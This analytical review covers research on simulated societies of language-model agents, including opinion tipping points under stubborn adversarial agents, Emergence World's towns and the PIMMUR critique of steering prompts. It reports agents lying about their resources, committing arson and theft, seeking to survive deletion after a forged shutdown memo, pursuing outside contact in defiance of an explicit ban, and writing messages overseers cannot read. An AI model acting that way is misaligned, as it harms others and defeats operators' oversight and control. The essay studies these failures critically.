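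Suppose agents lean towards A but most of the group currently supports B. The majority for B can last only if agents that see it mostly choose B again. This requires β to be greater than 1 and the bias to be smaller than a threshold:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β)

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the threshold is about 0.27. In the table, 95% of the group initially supports B (m = −0.9), and all agents update at once by the rule in every round.

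| Round | m with bias 0.1 (below the threshold) | m with bias 0.4 (above the threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 1 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| 2 | −0.93 | −0.62 |
| 3 | −0.93 | −0.41 |
| 4 | −0.93 | −0.02 |
| 5 | −0.93 | 0.64 |
| 6 | −0.93 | 0.97 |

With a bias of 0.1, an agent facing the initial majority picks A only 4% of the time, and the majority persists. With a bias of 0.4, the agent picks A 12% of the time. This is enough to shrink the majority, and as it shrinks, agents become more likely to leave it. Agents in the experiment updated one at a time, so actual runs were noisier than this.

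The threshold predicted the outcomes well. De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs per model and started ten runs of each with 95% of the agents on the side the model disfavoured. Groups tended to stay on that side if the pair was below the threshold, and returned to the favoured side if it was above. The share of pairs below the threshold was more than 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for the Gemini model and about 30% for the GPT-5 model.

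One of the Gemma pairs set "gender self-identification" against "biological sex classification". From an even split, groups consistently moved towards self-identification. When 90% of agents started with biological sex classification, nearly all of the 25 runs stayed with it. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B did not get stuck on this pair. Gemma groups always ended up supporting renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the starting split.

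To simulate an attack, the researchers added "stubborn" agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. Thirty-five stubborn agents among 50 regular ones moved a Gemma group to biological sex classification, and the group stayed there after the stubborn agents were removed. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. A permanent shift requires a pair below the threshold and enough stubborn agents to push the group past its tipping point. In the worked case with a bias of 0.1, the researchers' equations give a tipping point of about 0.28 stubborn agents per regular agent, or 15 for a group of 50.

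De Marzo and colleagues say that a share of adversarial agents below 10% was enough in some cases. The 35 in their main example made up 41% of the enlarged group, although fewer might have worked. The warning that a few attackers can permanently change a population's opinion is therefore true of some opinions and some models. The set-up also made conformity easy, because an agent had only the list and its own leanings to go on, and the researchers switched off or minimised the step-by-step reasoning that many deployed agents use.

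Other groups have recovered from an attack. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, had 12 agents decide whether to pass security alerts to a human or dismiss them, in a game that rewarded agreement with a partner. Adversaries that always dismissed alerts made the other agents more likely to dismiss them too. Once the researchers removed or replaced the adversaries, average behaviour moved back towards its earlier level, even after 30 rounds of pressure. The agents remembered only their last five meetings and never saw the whole group's position, which may have made a false majority harder to sustain. They also ran on Llama 3.1 8B, the model that did not get stuck in De Marzo and colleagues' example.

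### Changing how common a value is

Adversaries in these experiments follow a fixed script. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead varies how many ordinary members of a community hold a given value. Its simulated world, CIVA, has 25 GPT-4o agents and three factories. Each day, agents exchange short messages and choose actions, such as securing a place at a factory, looking for a better one, giving resources away or attacking another agent. Workers at a factory share its output equally. Each agent consumes about one unit of resources a day and drops out of the population if it can't.

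Even at full efficiency, the factories can together produce only 25 units a day, which is what 25 agents consume, so the world starts with almost no surplus. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a stress test, and selfishness might have much milder consequences in a world with more resources.

The researchers used prompts to change how 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the agents were guided by one of the ten basic values in a standard psychological theory, either strengthening that value or removing it. The main measure was the average population over the run, relative to its starting size. Removing benevolence from every agent quickly collapsed the community, while strengthening it stabilised the community. The population measure shifted abruptly when benevolence was removed from about 25% of agents. When the researchers strengthened the desire for power, the abrupt shift came at around 75%.

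Zhang and colleagues also estimated how many agents the community could lose before the decline would feed on itself. The figure was 19 in the unmodified community and about 5 without benevolence. Removing the desire for power also reduced it, to about 11, although that value seems an obvious one to remove from an AI system. Removing respect for tradition slightly increased it. Even benevolence had an unwelcome side, since communities that emphasised it showed more sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. (GPT-5 labelled these behaviours from the logs, so the counts depend on that model's judgement.)

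The exact tipping points deserve little weight. The figures for cooperation, fairness and communication come from three runs per setting. The researchers also warn that the thresholds for collapse depend on the model, although a check with a Mistral model gave a similar overall pattern. Values set by a prompt are also temporary and may not work like values learned in training.

CIVA provides little direct evidence that good individuals can form a bad group, because the researchers deliberately changed the individuals. It does suggest that an operator cannot judge a population by its average member. If a quarter of the agents can determine whether the community survives, a fault that an audit finds in only a quarter of them may destroy it.

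### From aligned individuals to safe groups

One well-run case would prove that individually aligned agents need not form a safe group, because the claim is only that this can happen. The agents would have to pass a test individually and then fail by the same standard as a group, with enough repeated runs to rule out chance.

The naming game's method comes close to this. Individual Llama 3.1 agents chose almost evenly between two letters, but all 40 groups settled on the same one, M. The choice of letter is harmless, and the result would matter much more for alignment if it also held for conventions about gender and race, which Flint Ashery and colleagues list as a next step.

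The opinion experiments deal with weightier subjects, but they define alignment in an unusual way. De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite opinion to the one it would have reached from an even split. Their pairs include cats and dogs, and contested political questions have no agreed answer for the group to depart from. On energy, where many people would call one side clearly better, the Gemma groups' opinion couldn't be changed permanently. Magistrali and Shani's result is closer to a real safety decision. A group treated two alerts quite differently, although a lone agent judged them almost identically. Both alerts were borderline, though, and no rule required the agents to escalate either.

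These cases show that tests of isolated agents can fail to predict what a group will do, which is enough to reject any argument that a system is safe just because each agent in it passed its tests. The naming game and the opinion experiments don't establish the more alarming claim that agents which reliably refuse to do something plainly harmful when alone will do it in a group, because neither included a plainly harmful task for agents to refuse.

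Testing individual agents is still useful despite these results. De Marzo and colleagues predicted tipping points from how one agent responds to a list of other agents' opinions, and the tilt towards M was visible in how one agent responded to two past meetings. Magistrali and Shani could forecast an attack's effect from the group's ordinary behaviour before the attack. Developers could therefore learn a good deal by testing a single agent with invented peers and histories, which takes much less computation than running a population. An attacker could use the same method, since a fabricated majority may sway an agent even without a real group.

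These experiments can't show how often groups go wrong in practice. The 60% figure for Gemma is the share of 100 opinion pairs, chosen by the researchers, on which a group could get stuck, and a different list would give a different figure. How many groups would actually get stuck depends on how often they start out lopsided or come under attack, and the researchers set both. In most of these experiments, every agent in a group also ran on the same model, whereas deployed agents will often meet agents built on other models. Estimating a real failure rate would require sampling the decisions that deployed agents make together, recording what each agent can see of the others' choices, and counting how often an adversary gets in.

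## Open-ended worlds that run for days

In an open-ended world, agents accumulate memories for days or weeks, pass laws that bind them later, and can run out of resources and die. By comparison, agents in the naming game remembered five meetings, and those in the opinion experiments remembered nothing. Researchers build open-ended worlds partly to look for behavioural drift, a gradual change in how an agent acts while its underlying model stays the same.

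Long, open-ended runs are harder to control and repeat. When a simulated town burns down, researchers can read the log and find a plausible chain of events, but they can rarely afford to rerun the same two weeks with one event removed.

In Project Sid (2024), an early attempt at scale, the company Altera AI placed large populations of agents in the video game Minecraft. According to Akkil and colleagues, the agents took on specialised roles, managed resources together and spread a religion. The simulation ran for four hours, or 12 days in the game, which is long enough to see a custom spread but not whether it lasts. Emergence World, which the New York company Emergence AI released in May 2026, ran for 15 days in real time.

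### A town with energy, laws and crimes

The study ran five towns with ten agents in each and the same roles, rules, starting resources and tools. Four towns each ran on a different model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mix of all four models.

Each agent has three memory systems. The software records what the agent sees, says and does in a log the agent can search. The agent also writes a diary and keeps a file on every neighbour, with labels such as "rival" and a level of trust. A few core beliefs go into a separate list called the "soul", which takes priority over everything else in the prompt. As the days pass, more of what an agent reads before acting is text it wrote itself, so an early mistake or grudge can persist.

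Every agent also has an energy level that falls constantly, and an agent whose energy reaches zero dies. Recharging costs credits. Agents start with three, and every few days they present their recent achievements and vote on who deserves more. An agent that wins nothing has to rely on gifts or theft, so agents have a reason to steal and to lie about being poor.

A proposed law passes if at least 70% of all agents vote for it. The proposer is counted as voting in favour, so a proposal in a town of ten agents needs six more votes. The results are binding. A successful proposal can amend the constitution, add a tool, or create or delete an agent.

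Agents read in their prompt that physical violence is criminal and theft is illegal, and in the arson tool's description that arson is an extreme crime. But the tools for these crimes work, because the researchers wanted agents to face a real choice. A thief can take up to ten credits, and a fire closes a building for four hours.

The prompts also push agents toward crime. Agents have to maintain their "influence", and the passage that forbids violence also lists punching and intimidation as ways to gain it. The conflict mediator's role description recommends physical confrontations, and the intelligence specialist's tells it to take what it can. The arson tool is only for characters driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads more like guidance for playing a role than a prohibition. The crime count therefore partly measures how a model handles contradictory instructions while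 playing a character. This is useful to know because deployed agents also get contradictory instructions, but the count is not a clean measure of willingness to do harm.

### Five different outcomes

The crime totals for the four single-model worlds come from a post on the company's website. Akkil and colleagues counted every successful punch, theft and arson over the whole run as a crime.

| World | Survivors (of 10) | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
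|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, extinct within 4 days | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, extinct within 7 days | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 (paper) or 352 (post) | 15 |

The two figures for the mixed world differ by almost half, and neither document explains why. Only the figure of 237 has a breakdown by agent.

The Claude agents began making laws on the first day, including a tax on inaction and a rule that research claims must be testable. By the end they had cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, although the prompt told agents not to vote for everything. Akkil and colleagues describe this as rubber-stamping. It could also be the kind of conformity that De Marzo and colleagues measured, but the votes alone are not enough to tell conformity from real agreement.

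In the Grok world, the first punch came within hours and the victim punched back at once. By the end of the first day, five agents had committed violations. A punch can't kill anyone in Emergence World, where agents die only when they run out of energy or the town votes to delete them. Press accounts still linked the violence to the extinction. Desmarais (2026), for example, described agents descending into "theft, intimidation, death and whole-of-society collapse". The violence may have distracted the Grok agents from earning and recharging, or they may have neglected both anyway.

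The GPT-5-mini agents never cast a vote and failed to take the actions they needed to survive. They committed only two crimes, but these made up 0.4% of all their actions, which implies that the ten agents took only about 500 actions in a week. One agent in the Claude world took 1,826. A low crime count can mean that agents respect the rules or that they hardly do anything, and a safety score that ignored activity would not distinguish between the two.

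The Gemini agents all survived, and their crimes kept rising until the run ended. They also talked a great deal and built elaborate shared stories with no basis in the recorded state of the world. This one world, built on one model, is far too little evidence for the inference in the company's post that models optimised for creativity may be structurally prone to instability.

### Violations in mixed company

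The mixed world had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Akkil and colleagues compared the share of each model's actions that broke the rules in the mixed world with the share in its own world.

| Model | Violations in the mixed world | Rate in the mixed world | Rate in its own world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 219 | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
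| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.04% | 0% |

These differences are the evidence for their claim that an agent's alignment depends partly on its neighbours, an effect they call "normative drift". By this account, a mostly law-abiding population restrained the Grok agents, and a lawless one corrupted the Claude agents. But both groups lived in the same town, and the explanation doesn't specify in advance which agents will behave better and which worse, as it needs to if it is to account for both changes.

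The drop in Grok's rate is the largest change. It could well be real, since much of the violence in the Grok world was retaliation, and a Grok agent among calmer neighbours has less to retaliate against. But the comparison also changes the roles. The 4.6% in the Grok world is an average over all ten roles, while the 0.4% in the mixed world covers only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. The conflict mediator and the resource strategist were in the first fights of the Grok world, and both ran on Gemini in the mixed world. A fairer test would compare the same three roles in both worlds.

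Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's violation rate depends on its model and not its role. They point out that the risk researcher broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions when running on Grok but in only 0.07% when running on Claude. The three Gemini agents in the mixed world are harder to explain this way. Two of them, the resource strategist Flora and the behaviour analyst Mira, committed 216 of that world's 237 violations. The third, the conflict mediator, committed three, although its role description was the one that recommended physical confrontations. Agents running on the same model in the same town therefore differed more than tenfold in their violation rates, and the difference must come from either their roles or chance events in their first few days.

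Crime in the mixed world rose steeply and then levelled off, and the researchers suggest this might reflect growing restraint. According to the company's post, seven of the ten agents died, and the deaths came as crime levelled off. Mira, one of the two main offenders, cast the deciding vote for its own deletion. The deaths are a simpler explanation than restraint, because fewer agents commit fewer crimes.

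### The case of Kade

The claim that attracted the most attention was that Claude agents which had been peaceful among themselves "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" when placed with agents running on other models. Akkil and colleagues made this claim in the company's post and suggested that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Donmez (2026) put it more strongly for the news agency Anadolu, writing in *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI* that the Claude agents "began engaging in theft, coercion, and other misconduct".

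All of this is based on three actions by one agent. The two Claude agents in the mixed world took 8,168 actions between them. Lovely, the community anchor, never broke a rule, while Kade, the risk researcher, did so three times, on or soon after the tenth day. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. By then Flora had been setting fire to buildings for days and had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each.

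Kade was retaliating against a particular attacker. If Kade had absorbed the norms of a violent town, one would expect offences against other agents too, probably increasing over time, but there were none in 4,122 actions. Nobody burned down a Claude agent's home in the Claude world, so the study can't show whether Kade would have retaliated as readily there against a lone arsonist among peaceful neighbours. Putting a single Gemini agent in Flora's role among nine Claude agents would test this.

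The numbers are also small enough for chance to matter. Kade's counterpart in the Claude world took 1,826 actions without a violation. Even if it had been just as likely to offend as Kade was in the mixed world, it would have had a clean record about one time in four. (This treats the three offences as independent. They were one quarrel, so the evidence of a difference is weaker still.)

The data do support a narrower but useful claim, that a clean record in peaceful surroundings does not guarantee restraint under attack, because a model with no recorded crimes in one environment committed some in another. Angelo (2026) missed this point in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, which presented Claude as the safest model and did not mention Kade's offences.

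### Deception in the world without crimes

The crime count covers only actions that have a dedicated tool, so it can miss lies an agent tells in ordinary speech. To find lies, Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify 70,489 logged actions in batches of 50. They then checked every action flagged as deceptive against the world's records of credits, votes and proposals.

| World | Flagged | Verified | Declared experiments | Not deception | Impossible to check |
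|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The world with no crimes had the most verified deception. In nearly every case, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent one, while the ledger showed it had credits to spend. The 11 "experiments" also involved false claims, but the agents had announced that they were studying how the town would react to them. The researchers left open whether these should count as deception.

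*How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), an article in the Indian Institute of Technology Madras magazine *Shaastra*, which interviewed the researchers, reports that Claude agents "stayed honest" when isolated from other models. The audit contradicts this, but it doesn't show that Claude was the most dishonest model. The Claude world had ten living agents for the whole run, while the Grok world was extinct within four days. Grok's crime figures imply about 4,000 actions in total, so its four verified lies amount to about one per thousand actions. If the other Claude agents were about as active as the risk researcher, their 18 lies came from about 18,000 actions, which is the same rate. Counting individual messages also exaggerates the total, because an agent that sends the same plea to five neighbours is counted five times. The 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes.

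It is unclear whether the agents broke a rule by lying. The researchers list deception among the explicit prohibitions, but the published versions of the prompt and the original constitution do not ban it, and the researchers define these "soft" violations as ones that break no explicit rule. The Claude agents may have been more careful about acts described as criminal in the prompt than about acts not mentioned there. If so, an operator who relies on a list of prohibited actions should expect problems with similar actions that are not on it.

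The study's audit, its most reusable part, verified only 39 of the 81 flags as deceptions. In one false positive, an agent correctly complained that a neighbour had robbed it and set a building on fire, and the classifier marked the complaint as a fabrication. Punishing agents for such flags would discourage them from reporting crimes.

Vote-buying and bribery show a similar gap between talk and action. The Grok agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five worlds, the records contain two confirmed vote purchases and no confirmed completed bribes. Counting suspicious messages would therefore greatly overstate how much corruption took place.

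All of these counts are minimums, because the audit could only check whether flagged messages were lies, not find lies the classifier had missed. The classifier also received at most 300 characters of detail per action, some batches failed and defaulted to "no violation", and a Gemini model judged the Gemini world.

### One published run per world

Akkil and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their study. They ran each configuration several times and found the overall character of each world consistent, but they published figures from one representative run and made no statistical claims about which model is better. To control costs, they used mostly small variants ("Fast", "Flash" and "mini") and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the Grok world. The flagship models might have behaved differently. They present their observations as illustrations of what the platform can measure,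 not as causal claims.

Some of the paper's conclusions go further than this allows. It states that a model without violations in a cooperative population "will produce retaliatory violations" in a different one, which generalises from Kade's quarrel to every such model. Thousands of actions from one town count as only one observation of a town. The paper also suggests that early warning is feasible because the worlds had diverged within the first week, but nobody predicted an outcome. The researchers assigned the labels afterwards, and in the mixed world, Flora's arson did not reach its highest reported daily total until the twelfth day.

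All the researchers work for Emergence AI, which built the platform and has an interest in showing that the platform reveals things other tests miss. The company ends its post by calling for formally verified safety architectures, in which software proves that an action is permitted before carrying it out. That may be a good idea, but the researchers didn't test it in any of the five worlds. They have released their prompts, configurations and logs, so outsiders can check much of this work.

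Akkil told *Shaastra* that an agent which receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. But hugs could also cluster because several agents were at the same party. Outsiders could test the two explanations by comparing agents who had just been hugged with agents in the same place at the same time who had not.

### Longer and rougher runs since May 2026

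The company published a sequel, Emergence World 2, in September 2026. It used more models and newer ones, but it is not an independent replication because the same company ran it. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* lists eight worlds, seven with a single model each and one with a mix. Other accounts count seven worlds in total. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. Most worlds ran for 16 days.

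The Grok world died out on the fourth day again. All ten agents ran out of energy, according to Inc. Russia, a business publication. This run used a newer version of Grok, so the second collapse is some evidence that the first was not a fluke, and it points to a failure to manage energy.

The researchers also staged emergencies. Between the fourth and seventh days, agents received messages with malicious links or instructions. In all seven surviving worlds, agents recognised the attack and warned the others, but some kept engaging with the material, and one tried to open a link again about 46 hours after the attack ended. On the tenth day, agents received a forged memo about a law that humans were supposedly preparing to shut the world down. No town checked the claim before acting on it. Agents in the Gemini world passed a law to preserve their heritage within 78 minutes. Those in the DeepSeek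 world published a correction in under three hours, and those in the Claude world took two days. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents that believed a shutdown was possible also looked for ways to survive deletion.

Staging a shock is better than waiting for one, because researchers know what happened and when. But every surviving world faced the attack, so researchers had no undisturbed copy to show what the agents would have done without it.

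The most serious result for alignment came from the Claude world, again according to *Inc. Russia*. The agents decided that they needed to contact people outside the simulation, divided up the work and received replies from four real people. They kept pursuing this goal through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in the prompt. When the researchers closed off all means of contact, the agents took a "vow of silence" and exchanged about 81% fewer messages. Kade's quarrel could be put down to provocation, but these agents kept pursuing a goal of their own after their operators had forbidden it. The ban may have failed because the goal was by then in ten agents' memories, where a new line in the prompt could not remove it. Giving a single agent the same memories and the same ban would show whether the group was necessary.

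Most of the headlines were about the agents' language. *La Nación* reports that the researchers could not understand up to about 55% of messages in the Gemini world, 50% in the GPT world and more than 40% in the Claude world. In the Qwen and Mistral worlds, the share was under 5% most of the time. Some of the phrases were ordinary jargon, such as "clean null" in the GPT world, which meant a verified absence of a signal. Any close group develops shorthand, so the figures do not show that agents were trying to hide anything. But messages that people can't understand are still a problem for an operator who plans to supervise agents by reading them.

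AI Village, an even longer run from the British non-profit AI Digest, has no experimental design. By June 2026 it had operated for 435 days, with 15 agents that each have a computer and maintain their own document of memories. Its co-founder Adam Binksmith told *Shaastra* that it resembles an ecosystem for an anthropologist to study. In one episode, the agents were testing a video game they had built, and one running on GPT struggled to progress. Another, running on DeepSeek, put itself in charge and demanded status reports every 30 seconds. This episode doesn't show how often DeepSeek agents take charge of others, but a researcher could measure that by placing one with a slow agent in a smaller world and repeating the run a few dozen times.

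## When a simulated-world result can be trusted

Suppose researchers find that agents steal more in a town full of thieves than in a peaceful one, and a company concludes that its own agents will behave worse among badly behaved neighbours. The company is relying on four premises:

- The difference between the towns is real and would reappear if the researchers ran both again.
- The neighbours caused the difference. An experiment that shows this has internal validity.
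- The number labelled "thefts" captures what the company means by theft. This is construct validity.
- The agents would act the same way outside the simulation. This is external validity.

The company needs all four, but a more modest claim needs fewer. For example, one simulated town that collapses is enough to show that a society of agents can collapse.

### Counting worlds instead of actions

Each action in a simulated world depends on earlier ones, so a run with 4,000 logged actions does not provide 4,000 independent observations. An agent whose credits are stolen may retaliate, which may prompt the thief to strike again. One chance encounter on the first day can lead to hundreds of violations by the tenth. In Emergence World's mixed town, two agents committed 91% of the crimes.

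In an invented example, researchers compare two sets of town laws, A and B, by running four towns under each and logging 4,000 actions per town. The table gives the share of actions that broke a rule.

| Run | Laws A | Laws B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 1% | 2.5% |
| Average | 3% | 2.5% |

If the researchers stop after the first run, they have 160 violations under laws A and 80 under laws B. Treating the actions as independent, they calculate that a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a million times. They announce that laws B are safer, but the next run would have reversed the result.

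Pooling the actions from all eight towns doesn't solve the problem. The totals are 480 and 400, and the same calculation gives such a gap a probability of about 0.6%, which most researchers would call significant. But when each town is treated as one observation, the averages differ by half a percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3.3 to +4.3 points, so the researchers can't tell which laws are better. Logging more actions in the same towns would hardly narrow that interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between towns.

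A few worlds can be enough when an effect is large. With one town each, A would come out worse than B half the time even if the laws made no difference. With three towns each, all of A's towns would come out worse than all of B's by chance only once in 20 times, and with four, once in 70. The naming game has 40 groups per model, well above this minimum, but Emergence World has only one published run per condition, which is too few.

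Akkil and colleagues can reply that they did repeat their runs and that each world kept its overall character. A table with one row per run would let readers weigh this evidence. Chen and colleagues defend unpredictable worlds more generally, arguing that apparent failures, such as agents inventing facts, often expose hidden assumptions in a system's design, so researchers should explore them instead of suppressing them. This is a good reason to search single runs for ideas to test. But if towns that start out identical can end up in very different states, an operator most needs to know how widely the outcomes vary, which requires repeated runs.

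### Prompts that suggest the result

Repeating a simulation doesn't make its result more trustworthy if the prompt tells the agents to produce that result, because every run includes the same instruction. Liu and colleagues (2024) studied how belief in fake news spreads among agents, and their prompt told the agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026), a review of such studies, reports that the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33% when the simulation was rerun without that instruction. Agents given the instruction had repeated it in their reasoning and endorsed the story, while those without it often asked for independent verification.

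The title is an acronym for six principles. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with each other, and keep memories over time. Researchers should exert minimal control over behaviour through the prompt, keep agents unaware of the hypothesis, and check the realism of their results against data on people. Of 576 studies in 350 papers, only 14 met all six. Most studies did well on profiles, interaction and memory, but fewer than half met each of the other three.

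The reviewers reran four more experiments, including one on whether trios of agents settle into "balanced" relationships, as when two friends share an enemy.

| Topic | Original set-up | Rerun | Outcome of the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Prompt asked for confirmation bias | No such request | Believers fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friends and enemies | Agents saw a list of who liked whom | Agents inferred it from conversation | Balanced trios fell from 61% to 34% |
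| Passing on a message | Prompt asked for accuracy | No such request | Messages drifted faster from the original |
| Following the crowd | Agents saw a tally of others' answers | Agents discussed the question | Agents followed the crowd less |
| Making friends | Agents saw how many friends each candidate had | Agents talked to candidates first | No clear change |

Four of the five results changed, but that proportion may not hold across the field, because the reviewers picked studies that had released their code and that steered agents or revealed the purpose of the experiment. The fake-news and message reruns are the cleanest tests because they removed only an instruction. The friends-and-enemies rerun also gave agents a harder task, since they now had to work out who liked whom. When the reviewers introduced the changes separately, making agents interact had almost no effect, while the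 result fell by 14 points with varied profiles and by 26 with a concealed purpose. The harder task is therefore probably not the main reason the result changed.

*The PIMMUR Principles* is about simulations of people, and it exempts studies concerned only with how a given collection of machines behaves. Those studies can drop some of its requirements, such as varied profiles. Steering still matters, because an operator needs to know whether agents will do something without a prompt that invites it.

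The review counts an instruction as steering if the simulation would still run without it but the reported behaviour would probably disappear. The suggestion in Emergence World that agents can gain influence by punching each other seems likely to count as steering.

Instructions may also have shaped some of the study's more attractive results. Akkil and colleagues describe how Lovely, one of the Claude agents in the mixed town, analysed 2,110 logged tool calls, registered four predictions in advance and cited earlier papers by other agents. They call this a "self-organized" research programme and present it as something short tests cannot reveal. But every agent reads in its prompt that science is the "richest calling" in its world, and that writing good blog posts raises its influence. Under the founding constitution, a discovery is recognised only if others can check the evidence for it.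 Lovely might well have done the analysis without this encouragement, but only a run without it could show that.

### Menus that offer arson

A simulation's tools can also prompt the behaviour that researchers observe. In hide-and-seek, the seekers developed box surfing by combining simple actions such as moving and grabbing. In Emergence World, arson is a single menu item that comes with a description of the sort of character who would choose it. The software also offers punching and intimidation when an agent's recent reasoning makes them seem relevant, so it may offer an agent violent actions just when the agent is angry.

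A language model already associates "arson" with thousands of stories about revenge, whereas the name of an action means nothing to a network trained from scratch until rewards give it a meaning. Researchers could measure the effect of the menu by building a second town in which agents can set fires only by combining fuel and matches, which lie among hundreds of harmless objects. If fires became rare there, the menu would account for most of the fires in the first town, unless the agents had failed to work out how to start one. Researchers should ask agents in a third town to light a campfire, to check whether they can.

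The original design was justified in including harmful tools, because deployed agents also choose from a set of tools that can do harm. An agent with access to a company's files usually has a command that deletes them, and the company needs to know whether the agent will misuse it. But the design was not justified in describing these tools as suitable for vengeful characters, because commands in ordinary file systems have no such descriptions.

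Suggestive instructions also distort comparisons between models less than they distort total counts. All five towns in Emergence World had the same prompt and tools, so these alone can't explain why the Gemini agents committed hundreds of crimes and the Claude agents none. If more runs confirm the difference, the models must respond differently to the same suggestions. But a different prompt could shrink the gap or reverse the order, so the result shows only how these models compare under this prompt.

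### What "crime" and "governance" measure

Emergence World measures institutional development by counting the articles that agents add to their constitution. The founding text makes voting compulsory and treats silence as a breach of civic duty, so high participation in the town hall may partly reflect obedience. Akkil and colleagues also acknowledge that the count does not show whether agents complied with the articles they passed. A stricter measure of governance would compare behaviour before and after a law takes effect. Researchers could check, for example, whether idle agents ever paid the Claude town's tax on inaction.

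The labels for whole worlds are even less reliable. Under the study's rubric, a world has collapsed if more than half of its original agents stop operating before the 15 days are over. Three of the five worlds (Grok, GPT-5-mini and the mixed town) met that definition, but the researchers applied the label only to Grok. They classed the GPT-5-mini world as "dysfunction", which their rubric reserves for worlds with an intact population, although all ten of its agents had died. Their conclusion that the worlds ended in a few distinct kinds of outcome depends on these labels.

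Even simple events are hard to count. The paper gives the number of fires Flora set as 28 in one place and 56 in another, without explaining the difference. Automated judges also make errors. In the GPT-5-mini world, the classifier flagged 23 violations, while the tool records show two crimes. Akkil and colleagues explain that the classifier also counted failed attempts and mentions of an act, such as a note in an agent's memory about a theft. They sensibly used the tool records for their crime totals.

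*The PIMMUR Principles* has the same weakness. Its finding that 50.6% of prompts steer agents averages the judgments of six language models, which disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 28% of the studies and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73%. On 33 simulations that people also assessed, the models' average agreement with people was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some models mistook ordinary personality descriptions for steering. The reruns are therefore better evidence than the audit that prompts can create results.

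Akkil and colleagues accept that terms such as "criminal events" and "governance" are imperfect stand-ins for the social concepts, and they use 11 indicators so that their picture of a world doesn't depend on any single one. For alignment research, a literal description of what an agent did is often enough. If an agent burns down a neighbour's home after reading that arson is a crime, its operator should know, whether or not a simulated town can have crime in the full sense.

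### Agents that recognise the experiment

Many simulated worlds are versions of famous experiments that language models have read about. The PIMMUR reviewers showed six current models the instructions from each study and asked them to infer its purpose. The models were right in 65% of cases overall. They were right in 91% of cases for studies of shared resources, which include GovSim's fishery, and in 25% for open-ended societies, although that category has only ten studies.

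An earlier check with older models gave an average of 51%, and the reviewers conclude that the problem grows as models improve. This is plausible, but part of the rise may come from the choice of studies, since the earlier check covered a different set of 39 papers.

A model that can name an experiment when asked may still not think about it while taking part. The friends-and-enemies experiment gives better evidence of such thinking, because agents frequently cited the relevant theory, by the psychologist Fritz Heider, while deciding whom to like. When the purpose was less obvious, an agent with two friends who hated each other typically remarked on the awkwardness and kept both, rather than taking sides as Heider's theory predicts.

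Human participants also guess what experimenters want. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1959 study by the psychologist Martin Orne that found an effect only among people who could state the hypothesis. Psychologists can often recruit people who have never heard of an experiment, but researchers who use language models have far fewer such subjects.

An agent can also know that its surroundings are artificial without knowing what the experiment is testing. In Emergence World this is easy to work out, because each agent's prompt calls it an "advanced AI agent" and names the model it runs on. Such an agent might treat arson as a move in a game and behave worse than it would in a real office, or it might suspect a test and behave better. Researchers can't correct for this unless they know whether it made the agent's behaviour better or worse.

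The best reply is that deployed agents can also identify themselves as AI systems. They run on the same models as simulated agents and also receive their instructions and surroundings mostly as text, so a simulation may resemble deployment more closely than a laboratory resembles a person's daily life. Researchers who make claims about deployed agents could test how close the resemblance is by comparing their simulations with logs of deployed agents facing similar choices. *The PIMMUR Principles* recommends a similar check for claims about people, in which researchers compare their results with data on people.

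### Closed worlds whose inhabitants know nothing else

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) proposed avoiding the problem by testing agents that have never learned anything about the outside world. He wanted to find designs for human-level AI that reliably cares about others, and to test them in closed simulations called simboxes before anyone trained them for the real world.

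The agents would be born, grow up and die in a low-technology setting, perhaps one with magic instead of machines. They would have no words for computation or simulation. Human judges would watch them, inspect their thoughts and score how closely their actions matched what the other agents would want. Information would generally flow out of the world but not back in, so the agents could not learn to please the judges. In the most demanding test, one agent would win enough power to rule the world. It could then keep that power at the others' expense, or give up its own life to resurrect and empower them.

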